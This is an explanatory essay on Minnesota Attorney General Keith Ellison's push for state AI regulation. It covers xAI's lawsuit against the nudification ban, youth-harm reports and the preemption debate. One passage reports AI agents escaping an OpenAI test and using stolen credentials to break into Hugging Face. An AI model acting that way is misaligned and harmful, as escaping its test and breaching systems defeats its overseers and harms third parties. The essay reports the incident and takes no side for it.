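Judge Donovan Frank of the federal district court in Minnesota ruled for Ellison twice. On July 31 he refused to issue an emergency order against the law because xAI's delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. On September 4 he denied the preliminary injunction for much the same reason and found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

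Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim, according to AI Challenge Watch, so neither ruling establishes that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed the same day. Frank then refused to block the law during the appeal, Miller (2026) reported on September 9 in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*.

The Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals granted xAI's request on October 2, 2026, putting the law on hold during the appeal (Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have doubted the law itself or only disagreed with Frank about the delay.

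It is also unclear whether the pause protects other companies. Reuters described the whole law as on hold, but xAI originally asked the court to bar enforcement only against itself, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of July 31. No later ruling is known, so the pause appears to remain in place in early December 2026. Ellison has also asked Frank to dismiss the lawsuit, but the judge put that request on hold on September 1.

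## Why does Ellison think states should regulate AI, and what is said against him?

Ellison's case for state regulation began with his argument, in 2024 and 2025, that technology companies were endangering young people and that government should set limits. His own known statements on how federal law should treat state AI laws date from 2026, when he wanted Congress to regulate AI too, as long as it left state laws in force. Advocates of preemption answer that AI is a national industry and that fifty sets of rules would burden it and help China.

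### Harm to young people

The Minnesota legislature ordered two reports from Ellison's office on how technology affects young people. Ravi Iyer, a psychologist who used to work at Meta, helped research and write both. Ellison signed the forewords, but the findings are his office's.

In his foreword to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Report on Emerging Technology and Its Effects on Youth Well-Being* (2024), Ellison compared social media companies to tobacco companies and wrote that their products "demand a modern regulatory response", but he did not mention AI by name. His office treated AI mainly as a coming risk that would worsen the bias of social media algorithms. Its main recommendations concerned social media design features such as endless scrolling and weak privacy settings. Ellison complained at the time that technology companies had "nearly unfettered access to our kids",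 according to Audacy's *AG issues report to legislature social media impact on kids*.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Report on Emerging Technology and Its Effects on Youth Well-Being* (2025) stated that "we no longer have to speculate about potential harms" from AI. It cited a survey in which 70% of teenagers had used generative AI and 24% used chatbots every week. In another survey, 40% of students knew of deepfakes shared at school. The report also described a Florida teenager who died by suicide after a sexualized relationship with a Character.AI chatbot.

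The office recommended age limits for chatbots that can hold sensitive or personal conversations. It also wanted limits on chatbot design to keep vulnerable people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, because they might ignore a simple notice. Its other main AI proposal would make everyone involved share responsibility for reducing fake images made without consent.

Ellison said of the second report that no parent "would willingly sign their child up to be a guinea pig" for technology companies. He called for "reasonable guardrails" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison releases report on AI and social media’s effects*, 2025).

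This evidence shows that many children use AI and that some have suffered badly, but it doesn't show how often chatbots cause harm. The office acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether new technology is good or bad for young people on average, and that some studies found that chatbots have benefits. But a design can be dangerous for some children even if the average child benefits, so the disagreement doesn't rule out narrow rules like these.

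### Why the states?

Congress could also regulate to protect children, so harm to children doesn't by itself explain why states should. Part of the case for state regulation, according to the 2025 report, is that states can learn from each other's laws. Ellison's office studied a California law on designing websites for children, which a court had blocked, and concluded that states should regulate how a product functions rather than what people express on it. Ellison's lawyers later used a similar distinction to defend Minnesota's nudification ban against xAI.

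The office found that very few people use their right to opt out of data collection. This was awkward for Minnesota because the state privacy act that Ellison enforces relies partly on such a right.

States can also use their consumer protection laws immediately. On December 10, 2025, the day before Trump signed his executive order, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Minnesota signed, but Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the group, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The attorneys general linked chatbots to several deaths, including the suicides of two teenagers. They asked for safety testing, clear warnings and recall procedures, and wanted the companies to commit to changes by January 16, 2026.

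The companies were free to refuse the letter's requests, but it carried weight because the signers could investigate and sue under existing laws. In October 2026, Ellison and other attorneys general used another existing procedure when they asked a bankruptcy court to protect children and consumers in any sale of Character.AI's business or assets, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). Character.AI's parent company was one of the companies that had received the December letter.

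In 2025, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office said it believed it could already act against manipulative designs. It still wanted new statutes because it expected companies to dispute in court whether a particular design was illegal, and a specific statute would give both sides more certainty.

### A federal floor

In 2026 Ellison took positions on several proposed federal laws. On February 10, Minnesota joined 39 other states and territories in supporting the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act and opposing the House version, partly because it would preempt state laws, according to NAAG's *40 State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Congress* (2026).

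On May 27, Ellison joined a letter from 44 attorneys general opposing the KIDS Act, a House bill. The coalition warned that the bill would broadly preempt state laws on online harms to minors, including harms from AI chatbots. The attorneys general again preferred the Senate bill, which would require platforms to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm and let states enforce stronger protections. Ellison said in his own statement that the KIDS Act "misses the mark in several extremely significant ways". He didn't mention preemption, and his office reported that he had emphasized the duty to take precautions. Many Republicans signed the letter, including the attorney general of Arkansas, who had not signed the November 2025 letter on the defense bill.

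Ellison went further on September 24, 2026, when he joined 25 other attorneys general, led by Letitia James of New York, in asking Congress to regulate AI immediately. They were prompted by a July incident in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The attorneys general asked for federal oversight of safety testing, public investigations of incidents and international cooperation to pace AI development, according to *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office. They also insisted that Congress not preempt state laws and that state officials have full authority to enforce the federal ones.

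Ellison said in a statement that the government already regulates aircraft and aspirin, and that "It is past time Congress do the same with artificial intelligence." In a line under the headline, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office also attributed a condition to him: "Legislation must not preempt state AI regulation". This line is the clearest known statement of his view on preemption, and it came nine months after the executive order.

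Ellison can consistently ask for a federal floor while opposing a ceiling or a moratorium, because only a floor would leave Minnesota free to set stricter rules.

The September letter had less Republican support than the letter about the KIDS Act. Connecticut Daily Intel (2026), in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, identified one Republican signer, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma. But some other Republicans shared the concern about AI agents. Fifteen Republican attorneys general, including Drummond, had written to OpenAI in August about the same incident. Colorado also signed the September letter, although Weiser had written in November 2025 that the best federal law would preempt most state rules.

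### The cost of a patchwork

Preemption's supporters worry most about the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules. A company has to find out what each state requires, even where the requirements turn out to be similar. Legislatures define AI differently and keep changing their laws. Google can more easily pay lawyers to follow these laws than a start-up can, so state laws meant to restrain large companies may protect them from competition. Trump argued in his executive order that compliance is harder for start-ups.

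AI rules vary among Minnesota's neighbors. Wisconsin requires political ads to disclose AI-generated content, while South Dakota bans AI-generated attack ads within 90 days of an election, according to GovTech, a news site about technology in government.

Suppose a small company sells software that makes campaign videos and places them online. Sixty days before an election, a customer orders an AI-generated attack ad and labels it as AI. On GovTech's description of the laws, the company could run the ad in Wisconsin but not in South Dakota. It has three choices:

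- It can check where each viewer is and when each state votes, and block the ad in South Dakota. It then has to build and maintain a similar system for every other state with its own rule.
- It can follow South Dakota's rule everywhere, which is simpler, but candidates in Wisconsin lose an ad that their own state allows.
- It can stop making political ads.

The company can obey both laws, but every option costs it money or sales. If it followed the strictest rule everywhere, South Dakota's law would in effect apply to the whole country.

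Ellison's office had met a version of this objection in 2024, before the fight over the moratorium, when Minnesota legislators said they didn't want the state to be isolated. The office responded with six model bills that other states could adopt too. It pointed out that many states had followed Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. States can reduce the patchwork by copying each other, without waiting for Congress.

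This reply is weaker than it seems, because states rarely copy a law exactly. The office based one of its model bills on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from commercial exploitation. It added exceptions for cover artists and satire, and extended protection to private individuals in non-commercial cases. These changes may be improvements, but a company would still have to follow two different laws.

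A better reply is that much of the industry's complaint may be about how strict state laws are, rather than how much they differ. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the industry was trying to avoid new state laws due to take effect in 2026. A company that only wanted uniformity could support a strict national law. But this reply doesn't answer the complaint of the small company in the example, which would benefit from a single rule even if it were South Dakota's.

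### Rules that cross state lines

A large state's AI laws can affect people who can't vote there. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to take transparency, safety and accountability measures, according to JURIST. From January 1, 2027, a New York law will require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, according to Connecticut Daily Intel. Training an advanced model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to make a separate one for each state. If New York required developers to change how they train their models, people in Texas would probably get the changed models too.

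The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on interstate commerce largely resolves the constitutional objection to state laws that affect people in other states, but a Texan could still reasonably complain about being governed by laws passed in New York.

The practical reply is that states can limit their rules to their own residents. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office proposed protecting people whose internet addresses showed they were in Minnesota, and excluding anyone who hid their location with a virtual private network (VPN). It noted that large companies already restrict services by location.

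State-by-state regulation works well for finished products, since a company can impose an age limit on a chatbot in Minnesota but not in Iowa. It works less well for requirements about how a model is trained or tested, because developers do that work before they know who will use the model. Reporting rules like New York's are less of a problem, since a developer can file a report in one state without changing the product in others.

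### Competition with China

Trump argued for a single federal standard partly by pointing to competition with China. If AI brings a large military or economic advantage, even a short delay could harm the United States. State legislators aren't responsible for foreign policy, and they don't see the intelligence that might show how close the race is. They could pass a rule that seems sensible for their own residents but weakens the country.

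The China argument has little to do with most of Minnesota's AI laws. A ban on making fake nude images does not obviously slow the development of advanced AI, and neither does a right to question an automated decision about a loan. The argument applies better to laws on advanced models, such as those of California and New York.

Ellison's office also argued in both reports that safety rules can help an industry. Rules for cars and food made consumers more comfortable with the products and protected careful companies from cheaper, unsafe competitors. This may be true of chatbots for children. But it doesn't show that regulated American developers would stay ahead of Chinese ones, because a model can be technically superior even if consumers don't trust it.

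The September 2026 letter made the China argument harder for Ellison to dismiss. The attorneys general wanted AI development to proceed at an "intentional pace", in the words of the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. That implies slowing at least some projects. Their answer to foreign competition was international cooperation, which requires other countries to agree. They noted that at least one Chinese lab had reported an incident like OpenAI's, so China may have its own reasons for caution, but that does not mean it would agree to cooperate.

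### National rules for developers

Some advocates of preemption want Congress to regulate how companies develop AI, while states keep their laws on how people use it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

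The attorneys general conceded part of the argument for federal regulation in September. They wrote that they were trying to hold developers accountable under state law, but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters" (quoted in ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks*, 2026). An AI agent that breaks out of a test in one state can attack computers in all fifty, and few states could employ enough experts to test the most advanced models.

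Ellison's comparison with aircraft and aspirin also fits a system in which federal and state governments regulate different things. Federal law largely displaces state rules on aircraft safety. It also forbids states to set requirements for over-the-counter drugs that differ from the federal ones, though injured patients can still sue. Similarly, for cars, his office's example, states can't set a different design standard where a federal one covers the same feature, but they license drivers and write traffic laws. Ellison's examples therefore don't support his position, though it is an ordinary one, since Congress does set minimum standards that states can exceed in other fields, such as the minimum wage.

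The strongest argument for Ellison's position is that Congress might replace state laws with weak federal ones. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the Obernolte-Trahan draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If states kept their own laws, their attorneys general could enforce them even if federal regulators were slow or reluctant to act. The drawback is that a developer might have to report the same incident to several governments.

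Development would also be hard to separate from use. Minnesota's nudification ban protects people from a particular use of AI by requiring companies to change what their tools can do. A company could argue that the ban regulates development and that federal law preempts it. The draft would not meet the September letter's condition that Congress leave state laws in place, and Ellison is not known to have commented on it.

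### What the states did in 2026

States kept legislating after Trump's order. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, reported in June that they were working on laws about how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Congress, meanwhile, had stalled. This supports Ellison's view that states can act when Congress does not.

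State legislators had also become more cautious. After governors vetoed or otherwise stopped some broad bills that they considered too hard on the industry, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias, legislators proposed narrower ones. Ellison can cite this as evidence that states correct their own mistakes without a federal ban. His opponents can reply that the governors' objections confirm that state laws can be burdensome, and that fifty narrow laws may be as hard to follow as a few broad ones.

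Minnesota took the narrower approach with its nudification ban. A bipartisan group of its legislators also proposed five bills, according to FOX 9's *MN lawmakers introduce AI regulations aimed at protecting children, curtailing surveillance*. One would keep children off chatbots, which goes further than the age limits Ellison's office had recommended for chatbots capable of personal conversations. Others would stop health insurers from using AI to make decisions and sellers from using it to change prices in real time. Insurers and retailers operating in several states would have to adjust, but the bills would affect how they use AI in Minnesota, not how developers train it.
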